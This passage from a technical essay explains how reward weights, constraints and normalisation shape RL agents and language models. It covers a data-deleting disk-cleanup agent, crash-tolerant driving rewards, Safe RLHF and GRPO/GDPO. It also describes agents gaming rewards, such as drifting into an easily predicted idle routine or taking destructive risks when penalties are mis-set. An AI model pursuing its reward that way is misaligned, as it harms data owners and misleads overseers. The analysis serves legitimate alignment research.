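Even a designer who can measure every term accurately must still choose the weights. In a weighted sum, the weights act as exchange rates between terms. If completing the task earns 1 point and destroying needed data subtracts K points, then K completed tasks make up for one loss. Only the ratio matters, so doubling both numbers doesn't change how the reward ranks the agent's possible behaviors.

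### The disk-space example, solved

With a task value of 1 and a loss penalty of K, the agent's average rewards are as follows.

| Course of action | Average reward | K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 0.95 − 0.02K | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Back up first, then delete | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ask the owner | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
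| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Backing up scores higher than deleting at once when K exceeds 0.05/0.02, or 2.5. If there is no room for a backup, asking the owner scores higher than deleting when K exceeds 12.5. If the owner can't be reached either and the only choices left are deleting and doing nothing, doing nothing scores higher when K exceeds 47.5.

The same weight can therefore be strict in one situation and lax in another. With K = 10, the agent backs up when it can. But if deleting is the only way to free the space, it will delete whenever the risk of a loss is below 0.95/10, or 9.5%.

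These thresholds assume that the agent correctly estimates the risk at 2%. If it estimates the risk at 0.1%, the first two thresholds rise to 50 and 250. With K = 20, such an agent would calculate an expected score of 0.93 points for deleting at once and choose that over the backup, but its actual average would be 0.55. Training on actual losses would eventually correct the estimate, but rare losses may not appear in training.

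Raising K is a poor substitute for a better forecast. A K of 51 would make the badly informed agent back up. But if a loss is only 20 times as bad as a completed task is good, the same K would make an accurate agent with no safer option do nothing when it should delete.

### The crash rates that driving rewards accept

The same calculation also works backwards, starting with a published reward and working out how much harm it allows. Knox, Allievi and colleagues did this for research on self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They reviewed 19 publications and examined ten closely. Nine of the ten had rewards that allowed the calculation, and for each of these they estimated the total reward for a car that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway and one that never leaves its parking place.

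Seven of the nine rewards scored a car that drove and then crashed higher than one that stayed parked. One of the seven gave 1 point per metre of progress, so a car that crashed after 500 metres received about 501 points, while a parked car received 0. Another was for a racing video game, where ordinary safety standards don't apply.

For the other two rewards, the researchers looked for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked score the same:

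G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for a trip. In one of these rewards, for crossing an intersection, waiting until time ran out scored −1, crossing safely scored 0.8 and crashing scored −10.1. So p is 9.1/10.9, or 0.835, which is about five safe crossings for every crash. Since each crossing is about 20 metres long, driving scores higher than staying parked even if the car crashes every 0.11 km.

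The other reward had a break-even point of about one crash per kilometre, the strictest of the nine. Even so, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds do and still score above break-even. The researchers had to assume some route lengths and speeds, but errors in those assumptions are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

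One defence of a low crash penalty is that an unskilled agent needs practice. If the penalty is high from the start, an agent that drives badly may learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a more competent agent, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. Either way, the final penalty should reflect how bad a crash is.

Designers often choose weights by trial and error. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards this way until the agent drove satisfactorily. This can produce a competent driver in the test environment, but it gives no reason to think that anyone would accept the resulting trade-off between progress and crashes.

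Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money instead. Governments already do this for some risks. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If freeing the disk space saves its owner $20 and recreating the lost data would cost $5,000, K should be 250. The method is harder to apply to a family's only photographs, but the designer would at least have to state a price and defend it.

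### A limit on harm instead of a price

Many designers find it easier to say how much harm they will tolerate than to price it. They can then solve a constrained problem:

maximise E[T] subject to E[C] ≤ d

E means the average over attempts, T is the task score, C is the measured harm and d is the limit. The usual method turns the limit back into a penalty whose weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ, changes during training. The agent maximises

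E[T] − λ(E[C] − d)

and after each round the program updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[C] − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of breaking the constraint. The price rises when harm is above the limit and falls when it is below.

Suppose the disk-space agent is allowed to destroy needed data in at most 0.5% of attempts. With λ at 0, it deletes immediately and causes a loss 2% of the time, so each update raises λ by 0.015η. When λ passes 2.5, the agent switches to backing up. Losses stop, and each update lowers λ by 0.005η until the agent goes back to deleting immediately. Over many rounds, it deletes immediately about a quarter of the time, which gives an average loss rate of 0.5%.

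The textbook warns about this kind of oscillation. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel propose a remedy based on engineering controllers. It sets λ using the current excess harm and how fast harm is changing, as well as the accumulated excess, which makes λ less likely to overshoot.

A steadier multiplier would not change what the constraint permits. The best policy under a 0.5% limit is to delete immediately a quarter of the time, because that raises the success rate from 0.90 to 0.9125. The agent therefore causes as much harm as the limit allows, even though a harmless option is available every time.

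Setting d to 0 removes the allowance, but then λ can rise and never fall, because measured harm can't be negative. If every useful action carries some risk, λ will keep rising until the agent does nothing. The method's mathematical guarantees also usually require some slack. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) states the requirement as "Slater-type regularity", which roughly means that at least one policy keeps harm strictly below the limit, and this is impossible when the limit is zero.

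### Learned multipliers in language models

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the method to chat models. They asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, with positive scores for harmful replies and negative scores for harmless ones. Ideally, no reply would score above zero for harm, but this was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average score instead. Several very harmless replies can therefore offset a harmful one.

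"Safe RLHF" compared its learned multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but still did worse than the learned multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. Over three rounds of training, the share of replies that human reviewers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness also improved. The later rounds added new human judgments and prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, so these gains weren't due to the multiplier alone.

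*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that such training doesn't guarantee that the finished model will stay within its limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that replace the average harm score with a high-confidence guarantee or constrain the whole distribution of scores.

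Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, score each violation as 1 and everything else as 0 so that harmless attempts can't offset harmful ones. Each limit is then a maximum violation rate, such as 1% for stepping on lava and 1% for letting the battery run low in their gridworld. The task weight and the constraint multipliers always add up to 1, so a constraint that the agent keeps breaking can come to dominate training. However, group-relative normalisation can distort these weights.

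A low overall rate of harm can still hide frequent harm in some situations. If 1% of tasks involve hospital servers and the agent destroys data in half of those, its overall loss rate is only 0.5%. A separate limit for every state would prevent this, but each state would then need its own multiplier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that a neural network has to estimate these multipliers. They say the standard update makes training oscillate severely because an overshoot in one state spreads to similar ones. In experiments, training was more stable with their modified update.

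Setting a limit on harm doesn't ensure that a trained agent will stay within it. In *GPAgentBench-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 485 simulated visits to a family doctor, in which the agent could question, examine, test, diagnose or treat the patient, or refer them to a specialist. They warn that a large enough reward for accuracy can outweigh an ordinary penalty for unsafe decisions. They therefore trained a model with the constrained method that Girgis and colleagues developed. The method did better than unconstrained training, but the model's safety remained far from clinically acceptable.

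The benchmark counts both missed and unnecessary referrals as safety failures, so an agent can't score as safe just by referring everyone. Among models without this extra training, Claude Opus 4.7 made the most accurate diagnoses, at 70.0%, but missed 67.2% of the necessary referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed only 40.3% but failed to treat 71.8% of the patients it should have managed itself.

### Strict priority for safety

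A designer might refuse to set any exchange rate between tasks and losses. Under strict priority, also called lexicographic order, the agent compares the risk of harm first and uses the task score only to break ties:

choose the lowest H(a), then the highest T(a)

H(a) is the expected harm of action a, and T(a) is its expected task score. This rule works well in the disk-space example, where backing up, asking and doing nothing all have zero risk and backing up has the best chance of success. But if the backup had a one-in-a-million chance of overwriting something valuable, the agent would reject it, however useful the free space was. Since almost every real action carries some risk, strict priority tends to produce an agent that does nothing.

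The usual repair is a tolerance. The agent considers only actions whose task score is within ε of the best available, then picks the safest:

minimise H(a) subject to T(a) ≥ T_max − ε

With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, deleting immediately and backing up both qualify, so the agent backs up. If ε is 0.02, only deleting immediately qualifies and the agent chooses it whatever the risk, so a small tolerance in effect gives priority to the task.

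The designer could instead tell the agent to ignore any risk below, say, 0.1%. The agent would then ignore a 0.09% risk of losing data, although taking that risk 1,000 times gives it a 59% chance of causing at least one loss.

A weighted sum can approximate strict priority for one term if the other term is small enough. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a paper on training search agents, scores both the answer and the agent's progress in finding evidence from 0 to 1, and gives progress a weight of 0.25, so a perfect answer always outranks a completely wrong one. Progress can still change the ranking of partly correct answers. An answer score of 0.6 with full progress totals 0.85, which is more than an answer score of 0.8 with no progress.

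The same approach can ensure that every attempt with a loss scores below every attempt without one. For the disk-space agent, any K above 1 is enough. But even when the scores rank outcomes correctly, the agent may not rank risks correctly. At K = 2, an attempt that frees the space and destroys the data scores −1, which is worse than doing nothing. Yet deleting at once averages 0.91 and backing up averages 0.90, so the agent takes the 2% risk of a loss.

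### Scoring by the weakest term

In a plain sum, a high score on one term can always make up for a low score on another at the same rate. A concave function, such as a square root, reduces the benefit of improving a term that is already high. Worst-term scoring goes further and counts only the lowest score:

R = √T + √O or R = min(T, O)

Suppose one way of clearing the disk scores 1.0 for the task and 0.2 for preserving options, while another scores 0.6 for both. Adding the scores gives 1.2 either way. Adding their square roots gives 1.45 and 1.55, and the worst-term rule, which takes only the lower score, gives 0.2 and 0.6, so both of these rules favour the second, more balanced approach.

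Under the worst-term rule, an agent that scores 0.6 for options gains nothing by raising its task score from 0.6 to 1.0. Square roots always reward improvement, but they still set an exchange rate between the terms, which changes with the scores and is harder to state.

These rules can also fail to protect against catastrophe. Suppose the agent scores 1 for freeing the space and 1 for losing nothing, and the reward is the lower of the two scores. If destructive attempts also free the space, deleting at once succeeds on both counts 93% of the time and backing up does so 90% of the time, so the agent deletes at once. Destroying the data scores 0, the same as leaving the task unfinished, which is equivalent to setting K to 1. Multiplying the two scores gives the same result, as does withholding the task reward after a loss.

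The evidence for multiplying rewards is mixed even without a safety term. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, trained three small language models on science questions, with rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. Multiplying the rewards gave a higher overall score than adding them for one model (44.40 against 41.44) but a lower one for the other two (54.27 against 63.18, and 67.55 against 68.71).

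Liang and colleagues argue that weights are an unreliable way to control trade-offs because rewards differ in scale and calibration. Their method trains the model to follow a separate policy for each reward, plus a "negative" policy that represents answers failing on any of them. It combines the policies' predictions as the model writes, favouring the reward policies and steering away from the negative one. This gave the best overall score for all three models. Users can also change the balance between rewards without retraining, though someone still has to choose that balance.

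### Whether one number is enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising a reward is enough to produce intelligence and all its associated abilities, and that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as different attitudes to risk. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective.

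Critics' main mathematical objection to a weighted sum is that it can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose an agent can clear a disk in three ways. The first scores 1 for space freed and 0 for options preserved, the second scores 0 and 1, and the third scores 0.4 on both. If the two weights add up to 1, the third way always scores 0.4 overall, while at least one of the others scores 0.5 or more. The owner might prefer the third way, but no choice of weights will make the agent pick it.

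This is a good objection to weighted sums but not to combining the terms into a single number, because the worst-term rule also produces a single number and does select the compromise. The example also depends on caring about each individual result rather than the average. An agent that tossed a coin between the extremes would average 0.5 for both space and options, which beats the compromise, but someone with only one disk would end up with either no free space or no options.

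Vamplew and colleagues also point out that no single number can represent strict priority in general. For a fixed list of actions, a large enough penalty K gives the same choices as strict priority. But if the agent has to distinguish risks that differ by one in a million, K may have to be around a million.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single reward can represent preferences exactly when they satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice and a fifth about how delay affects value. The dispute over safety mostly concerns two of the four standard axioms.

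Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Strict priority violates this. If A is freeing the space, B is doing nothing and C is destroying the data, any chance of C, however small, makes the gamble worse than B. With no chance of C, the gamble is just A, which is better than B, so no probability makes the gamble exactly as good as B.

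Under independence, mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't reverse their order. A limit on average harm can violate this, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small example. The disk-space task is another example. With a 1% limit, backing up is acceptable but deleting at once is not. If a coin toss decides whether the agent acts at all, the chance of a loss from deleting at once falls to 1%, which meets the limit. Deleting at once then ranks higher because it has a 47.5% chance of freeing the space, compared with 45% for backing up.

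Such a reversal is hard to defend, because the coin toss doesn't make deletion any safer when the agent does act. Continuity is also plausible, since people accept a tiny risk of death whenever they drive to a shop. A designer who accepts these axioms has to accept an exchange rate between tasks and losses, even if nobody writes it down.

Not everyone accepts weighting the terms against each other. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward rules out goals that people regard as incomparable or impossible to measure on a common scale. A designer might see a patient's privacy and a tidy disk this way. The agent still has to act, though, and its choices will reveal some balance between the two.

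*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that rewards that depend only on the current situation and action cannot express some tasks. For example, an agent may be allowed to delete either of two copies of a file but not both. A reward based only on the latest command can't express this rule. The designer can often solve the problem by recording more information, in this case which copies remain, and basing the reward on that too.

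The practical case for separate rewards is stronger than the mathematical one. Vamplew and colleagues argue that separate rewards let people see which objective went wrong, let them change the balance when priorities change, and help an agent recognise an unfamiliar trade-off and defer to a person. A designer can get the first benefit from a composite reward by recording each term before adding them up. The other two require an agent that has learned about the objectives separately.

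### Adjusting the weight while the agent works

A designer who can't choose a penalty weight in advance can let it respond to events. Overman and Bayati do this with their variant of the AUP penalty, in which other models score how far each action departs from a cautious baseline. After every step, a controller changes the weight:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss − α)

The loss measures harm from 0 to 1, α is the target rate, and η sets the size of the change. The rule is nearly the same as the one for updating a Lagrange multiplier, but it runs while the agent is in use and doesn't retrain the model. With η = 0.1 and a 5% target, a full violation raises λ by 0.095 and each clean step lowers it by 0.005. One violation therefore makes the agent more cautious until 19 clean steps have cancelled the increase.

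The method comes with a guarantee. After t + 1 steps,

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. The proof relies on the baseline being harmless. Above λ̄, the agent causes no loss, so λ starts to fall and can never rise more than one step beyond λ̄. Since λ goes up whenever losses exceed the target, a ceiling on λ also limits the total excess loss. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations that the agent faces.

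The guarantee can be loose at first. If λ̄ were 1, λ started at 0, η were 0.1 and the target were 5%, the average loss could be as high as 16% after 100 steps, but no higher than 5.11% after 10,000.

The results on the MACHIAVELLI text adventure fit this pattern. The agent overshot the strictest target, with 6.2% violations against a target of 5%, which Overman and Bayati attribute to each run lasting only 100 steps. The controller also used higher weights for stricter targets, with the peak value of λ averaging 0.82 for the 5% target, 0.57 for 10% and 0.49 for 15%.

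The central assumption was easy to satisfy in the game because the loss counted only violations beyond those of the baseline action, so the baseline's loss was zero by definition. A real agent may have no harmless fallback. Even doing nothing can be dangerous if a full disk prevents a hospital from saving new patient records.

The controller also needs a report of each loss. Overman and Bayati prove that a reporting delay of up to D steps adds at most D/(t + 1) to the limit on the loss rate after t steps. If an agent takes 100 actions a day and owners need a month to notice missing files, D is about 3,000. After 10,000 actions, this delay could add 30 percentage points to the limit.

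Even with immediate feedback, a guarantee about average harm doesn't rule out an unrecoverable loss. A target loss rate of 0.1% allows about ten losses in 10,000 deletions, and the first could be the only copy of a hospital's records.

The controller is especially unsuited to such losses because it raises λ only after one occurs. Every safe step lowers λ, so the agent becomes less cautious over a long clean record until something goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to find the right weight for minor violations, but the correction comes too late to save an irreplaceable file. A target of zero would stop λ from falling, though λ would still rise only after the first loss. The designer could prevent even that loss by starting λ at λ̄, but the agent would then always choose the fallback.

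Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with monitoring of individual actions. For the disk-space agent, a monitor could block any deletion of protected data, whatever the current value of λ, until a program confirms that a readable second copy exists.

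## How the training algorithm changes the weights

Once a designer has chosen the weights, the reward ranks any two attempts, but the ranking doesn't determine how strongly training will push the agent from one towards the other. Group-relative training subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction shifts every reward in the group by the same amount, so it doesn't change the weights. The division, however, can cancel a weight or shift influence from one term to another.

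### A bigger penalty mostly mutes the task term

The table shows four attempts at the disk-space task under two penalties for destroying needed data, 2 points and 101 points. The destructive attempt also frees the space, so it scores −1 or −100.

| Attempt | Reward (penalty 2) | Advantage | Reward (penalty 101) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes at once, loses nothing | 1 | +0.90 | 1 | +0.58 |
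| Asks the owner, frees nothing | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | +0.56 |
| Backs up, then deletes | 1 | +0.90 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Deletes at once, destroys the only copy | −1 | −1.51 | −100 | −1.73 |

With the smaller penalty, the rewards average 0.25 and have a standard deviation of 0.83. With the larger one, they average −24.5 and have a standard deviation of 43.6. Raising the penalty about fiftyfold makes the push against the destructive attempt only 15% stronger. Most of the change is in the scores of the other three attempts. A success scores 1.21 above a failure with the smaller penalty but only 0.02 above it with the larger one, so the agent then learns almost nothing from this group about whether to free the space. With the larger penalty, training also reinforces the attempt that freed nothing.

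If the destructive attempt is the only one that differs, the size of the penalty drops out completely. Suppose the other three attempts earn 1 and the destructive one earns 1 − K. The standard deviation is then 0.433K, and the destructive attempt lies 0.75K below the average, so its advantage is

−0.75K / 0.433K = −1.73

If one attempt in a group of G receives a penalty K and the others all score equally, its advantage is −√(G − 1), which depends on the number of attempts and not on the harm. A K of 0.01 gives the same result as a K of a million, so training discourages an attempt with a trivial formatting slip as strongly as one that wiped a hospital's records.

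This ceiling can make a penalty ineffective, however large it is. Backing up has a higher average reward than deleting immediately when K exceeds 2.5, but in groups of two immediate deletions and two backups, the average update favours deletion at any K. About 96% of these groups contain no loss, and in those the two deletions have a combined advantage of about +0.11 on average, because deletions succeed slightly more often. Nearly 4% contain a loss. When four advantages average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, no two of them can add up to less than −2, so the losses can lower the overall average by at most 0.08. In groups of 64 with the same even split, a large enough penalty does make the average update favour backing up. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the threshold is 2.5 at any group size.

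Girgis and colleagues give a formula for what happens to the weights:

effective weight = written weight × (term's standard deviation ÷ total reward's standard deviation)

In the table, raising the penalty from 2 to 101 barely changes the catastrophe term's effective weight (from 1.04 to 1.00) but reduces the task term's from 0.52 to 0.01. All the terms share the same denominator, so changing one term's weight changes the effective weights of all the others.

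This matters most when the weights are meant to adjust automatically. When Girgis and colleagues added the terms before normalising in their lava-and-battery gridworld, violations fell to nearly zero early in training, although the limits allowed 1% and the learned penalty weights were small. The effective weights were larger than the learned ones and much noisier, and at one point the goal and the lava swapped order of importance. The same distortion can also increase violations. In a driving simulation, the model kept improving its progress along the route but missed its target for staying on the drivable road, even though staying on the road had almost the highest possible weight.

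The proposed remedy is to normalise each term before applying the weights. This raised the overall score on the driving benchmark (on a scale of 0 to 1) from 0.743 to 0.774 in ordinary scenes and from 0.436 to 0.516 in scenes where the car had to recover from mistakes. A constrained version of PPO, which doesn't compare attempts within a group, scored 0.737 in ordinary scenes and 0.536 in recovery scenes, so the remedy mainly fixes a problem that group-relative training created.

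### The dark-room experiments

The same division can make a tiny bonus account for most of what an agent learns. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) studied agents that earned a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. The title refers to the puzzle of why minds that try to minimise surprise don't find a dark, empty room and stay there.

Wang trained language models in ALFWorld, the text simulation of household tasks. At each step, the agent predicted features of what it would see next, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program compared the prediction with the actual observation and gave it a score Φ from 0 to 1. The prediction reward at step t was the change in that score:

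r = λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

The coefficient λ was normally 0.1. Completing the task earned 10 points, failing earned 0, and an invalid action lost 0.1. Over a whole attempt, the changes in score add up to the last score minus the first, so the prediction reward can't total more than 0.1 points, or 1% of the reward for success.

Suppose, though, that every attempt in a group fails. The total reward of attempt i is then

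Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ − pᵢ

where C is the task reward they all share, sᵢ is the attempt's total change in prediction score and pᵢ is its penalty for invalid actions. If the penalties vary much less than the prediction rewards, the proof takes one line. The attempt's distance from the average is λ(sᵢ − s̄), the standard deviation is λσₛ, and dividing gives

advantage = (sᵢ − s̄) / σₛ

The coefficient λ cancels out. If four failed attempts have prediction totals of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether a full prediction score is worth one point or a thousandth of a point. If the penalties vary much more than the prediction rewards, the penalties determine the advantages, and λ again makes no difference. λ matters only when the two vary by similar amounts, or when both vary so little that the tiny constant the software adds to the denominator is no longer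 negligible.

The amplification was stronger because the software calculated the average and standard deviation over all the steps of all four attempts, up to 200 values, instead of over four totals. With that many values, a single step can have an advantage of about 14. In groups where every attempt had failed, Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9, positive or negative, compared with about 0.1 without dividing by the standard deviation.

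Wang then tried three coefficients on the 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives each run's success rate, averaged over its last six checks during training.

| Training setup | λ | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction reward | – | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward | 0.03 | 0.0% |
| Prediction reward | 0.1 | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 0.1 | 51.6% |
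| No prediction reward, no division | – | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward, groups of failures dropped | 0.1 | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, learned critic (PPO) | 0.1 | 37.5% |

The largest advantages were 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2 at the three coefficients, with no trend across a tenfold range, as the proof predicts.

With λ at 0.1, the 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose to 34.4% after 25 training steps, then fell to zero by step 85. The 1.7-billion and 8-billion models reached zero by training steps 30 and 65, respectively. All three ended with perfect prediction accuracy, but their attempts ran to the 50-step limit without success. A collapsed 1.7-billion model repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for a healthy model of the same size, and visited an average of 1.25 locations per attempt instead of 4.6. It also took far fewer invalid actions, so a developer who checked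 only formatting and rule-following would have judged it the better agent.

The collapse reinforces itself because the agent succeeds less often as it becomes more predictable. More groups then contain only failures, and in those groups the prediction reward controls the update. Once every group contains only failures, no task signal remains to help the agent recover. Wang removed the division from one run 70 training steps after its success rate first hit zero, and the agent still had no successes at any of the 11 later checks. Phasing out the prediction reward during the early improvement prevented the collapse, with 40.1% success, but phasing it out more slowly did not.

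Removing the division from the start was the most effective fix. In a larger evaluation of 140 games, the repaired agent scored 52.9%, compared with 42.9% for the ordinary agent without a prediction reward. The agent trained with neither the division nor the prediction reward scored 57.9%, so the gain came from changing the algorithm, and the prediction reward added nothing measurable.

The fixes correspond to known variants of GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes GRPO as dividing by the standard deviation, Dr. GRPO as omitting that division, and DAPO as changing which groups contribute. Dropping groups of failures, as DAPO does, kept Wang's agent from collapsing but discarded between 23% and 77% of its training data at each step.

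PPO uses a second model, the learned critic, instead of comparing attempts within a group, so it never divides by the tiny standard deviation of a group of failures. The PPO agent didn't collapse, and its prediction accuracy never rose above 0.60. Wang had no PPO run without the prediction reward, so the 37.5% result can't show whether the reward helped or hurt. Another method, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole training batch, also didn't collapse, with 48.4% success against 55.2% without the prediction reward. The risk of collapse therefore seems to come from dividing by the spread of a small, similar group.

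Wang gives strong evidence for the mechanism but more limited evidence of how often it will matter. All the main runs used Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters, one training framework and a quarter of the usual training budget, and most variants had only one run. The collapse did recur in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where success fell from 60.4% to 1.0% in the easier version and from 29.2% to 0.5% in the harder one. A third environment, a set of rooms with hidden rules, was so hard for the small model that its success rate had almost no room to fall.

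The form of the reward matters too. Wang rewarded the agent for changes in the accuracy of its own predictions, and the agent could raise that accuracy by going somewhere little happened. When Wang replaced this reward with random numbers that varied by the same amount, success fell to 23.4% but the agent never became stuck at zero. Wang's reward also didn't use probabilities or a proper scoring rule. The ALFWorld agents that received a Brier reward for forecasting their own failure also trained in groups, but their task success hardly changed. A calibration term therefore doesn't have to make an agent settle where prediction is easy, but giving the term a small weight doesn't prevent this.

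Wang also tried teaching the predictions separately from the reward, by training the model on the right answers. In the 140-game evaluation, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate averaged 59.5% over three runs, compared with 44.1% for ordinary training. Shuffling the answers so that they no longer matched the situations worked at least as well, so the benefit didn't come from learning to predict. This method avoids the cancellation, but with the 8-billion-parameter model, success fell to zero in two of the three runs that used the correct answers.

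### Normalising each term separately

Adding the terms before normalising also throws away information about how an attempt earned its total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed normalising each term on its own. For each term k, their algorithm compares the attempts in a group:

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean of rₖ) / standard deviation of rₖ

It then adds the results, with weights if the designer wants them:

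A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

Finally, the algorithm subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation across the whole training batch, which keeps the updates from growing as the designer adds reward terms. This step rescales every group by the same factor, so it preserves the balance between the terms.

In the simplest example, two attempts can each earn up to one point on each of two terms. If one attempt earns nothing and the other earns 1 point, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. If the other attempt earns both points, GRPO still gives −1 and +1. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second. (Liu, Dong and colleagues print smaller figures because their standard deviation divides by one less than the group size.)

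Another kind of merging can occur in a larger group. Suppose the disk-space agent earns a reward of 1 for freeing the space and 1 for keeping the data recoverable.

| Attempt | Task | Option | Total | GRPO | GDPO before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes at once | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| Deletes at once | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| Asks the owner, frees nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.73 |
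| Backs up, then deletes | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.73 | +1.58 |

GRPO gives the reckless successes and the careful failure the same advantage, because each totals 1. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that this holds for any two mixtures with the same total if the terms are added before the advantage is computed. GDPO does give them different advantages here, but it discourages the careful failure more strongly, because only one attempt in four failed at the task, which makes failing rarer than losing the option. A designer who wanted caution would have to raise the option weight.

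Like GRPO, GDPO can fail to distinguish attempts that earn the same total reward in different ways. If three attempts score 1, 1 and 0 on one term and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, and the terms have equal weight, the normalised scores cancel and every advantage is zero under both methods. Liu, Dong and colleagues describe this example but write that GDPO would give the attempts non-zero advantages.

The experiments mostly favour GDPO, by modest margins. In tool calling, averaged over five training runs, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. In mathematics, the reward terms favoured correct answers and short ones. On AIME, a set of competition problems, a small model trained with GRPO got 23.1% right and exceeded the length limit on 10.8% of answers. With GDPO, it got 29.4% right and exceeded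 the limit on 6.5%. The untrained model had scored 29.8% but nearly always exceeded the limit, so GDPO shortened the answers without the loss of accuracy that GRPO caused. In a coding task with three reward terms, GDPO reduced bugs and overlong answers, while pass rates stayed about the same.

One of their comparisons complicates Wang's advice. Removing the division from ordinary GRPO left tool-calling accuracy at 29.3%, but no answers had the correct format. Correctness scores ranged from −3 to 3 and format scores only from 0 to 1, so without normalisation the correctness scores may have outweighed the format scores. Removing the division preserves the designer's scales, which helps only if the designer chose them carefully.

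### Weights have to come after normalisation

Normalising each term separately goes to the other extreme and erases the term's scale. In the four attempts in the first table, the task scores are 1, 0, 1 and 1, and only the last attempt destroys data. Whether the designer sets the penalty in the catastrophe term at 2 points or 101, GDPO gives −1.15 both to the attempt that asks the owner in vain and to the one that destroys the only copy.

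The weight therefore has to multiply the normalised term. With a weight of 5, the destructive attempt then gets −8.08, the failure +1.15 and each clean success +3.46, before the batch step. A success stays 2.31 above a failure at any catastrophe weight, so the penalty no longer obscures differences in task completion within the group. Ye and colleagues also apply their weights after normalisation when training models to describe images, with separate terms for correctness, coverage and language.

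Weighting a term after it has been normalised can't restore the differences in severity that normalisation removed. If the penalty is 2 points per destroyed file, and only one attempt in a group of four destroys any, its normalised penalty is 1.73 whether it destroys one file or fifty. The difference reappears only when another attempt in the group does an intermediate amount of damage. Normalisation also magnifies trivial differences. If three attempts score 0.90 for preserving options and the fourth scores 0.89, the fourth gets −1.73 on that term, the same as if it had closed off every option.

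That may be why separate normalisation did badly in the dark-room setting. Wang normalised the prediction reward on its own and limited its contribution to λ. The agents didn't collapse, but in the 140-game evaluation two runs scored 27.9% and 32.1%, while matching runs without the prediction reward scored 42.9% and 40.7%. Verma tried four versions of a different per-term method, also called GDPO, and none worked.

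Even a correctly placed weight may have little effect if one term is much easier to satisfy than the others. In the mathematics experiments, Liu, Dong and colleagues lowered the weight on short answers from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, but the share of overlong answers barely changed. It clearly rose on AIME only when the weight reached 0.25. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. It also made the effect of adjusting the weight more predictable.

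The weights can also be learned. Girgis and colleagues compared GDPO with their constrained method, which also normalises first but raises the weight on any requirement the model isn't meeting. On school mathematics problems, their 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% correctly. GDPO's model answered 76.8% correctly, and its answers were much shorter. These differences are partly due to the constrained method having an explicit target for correctness.

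### Mixing policies instead of rewards

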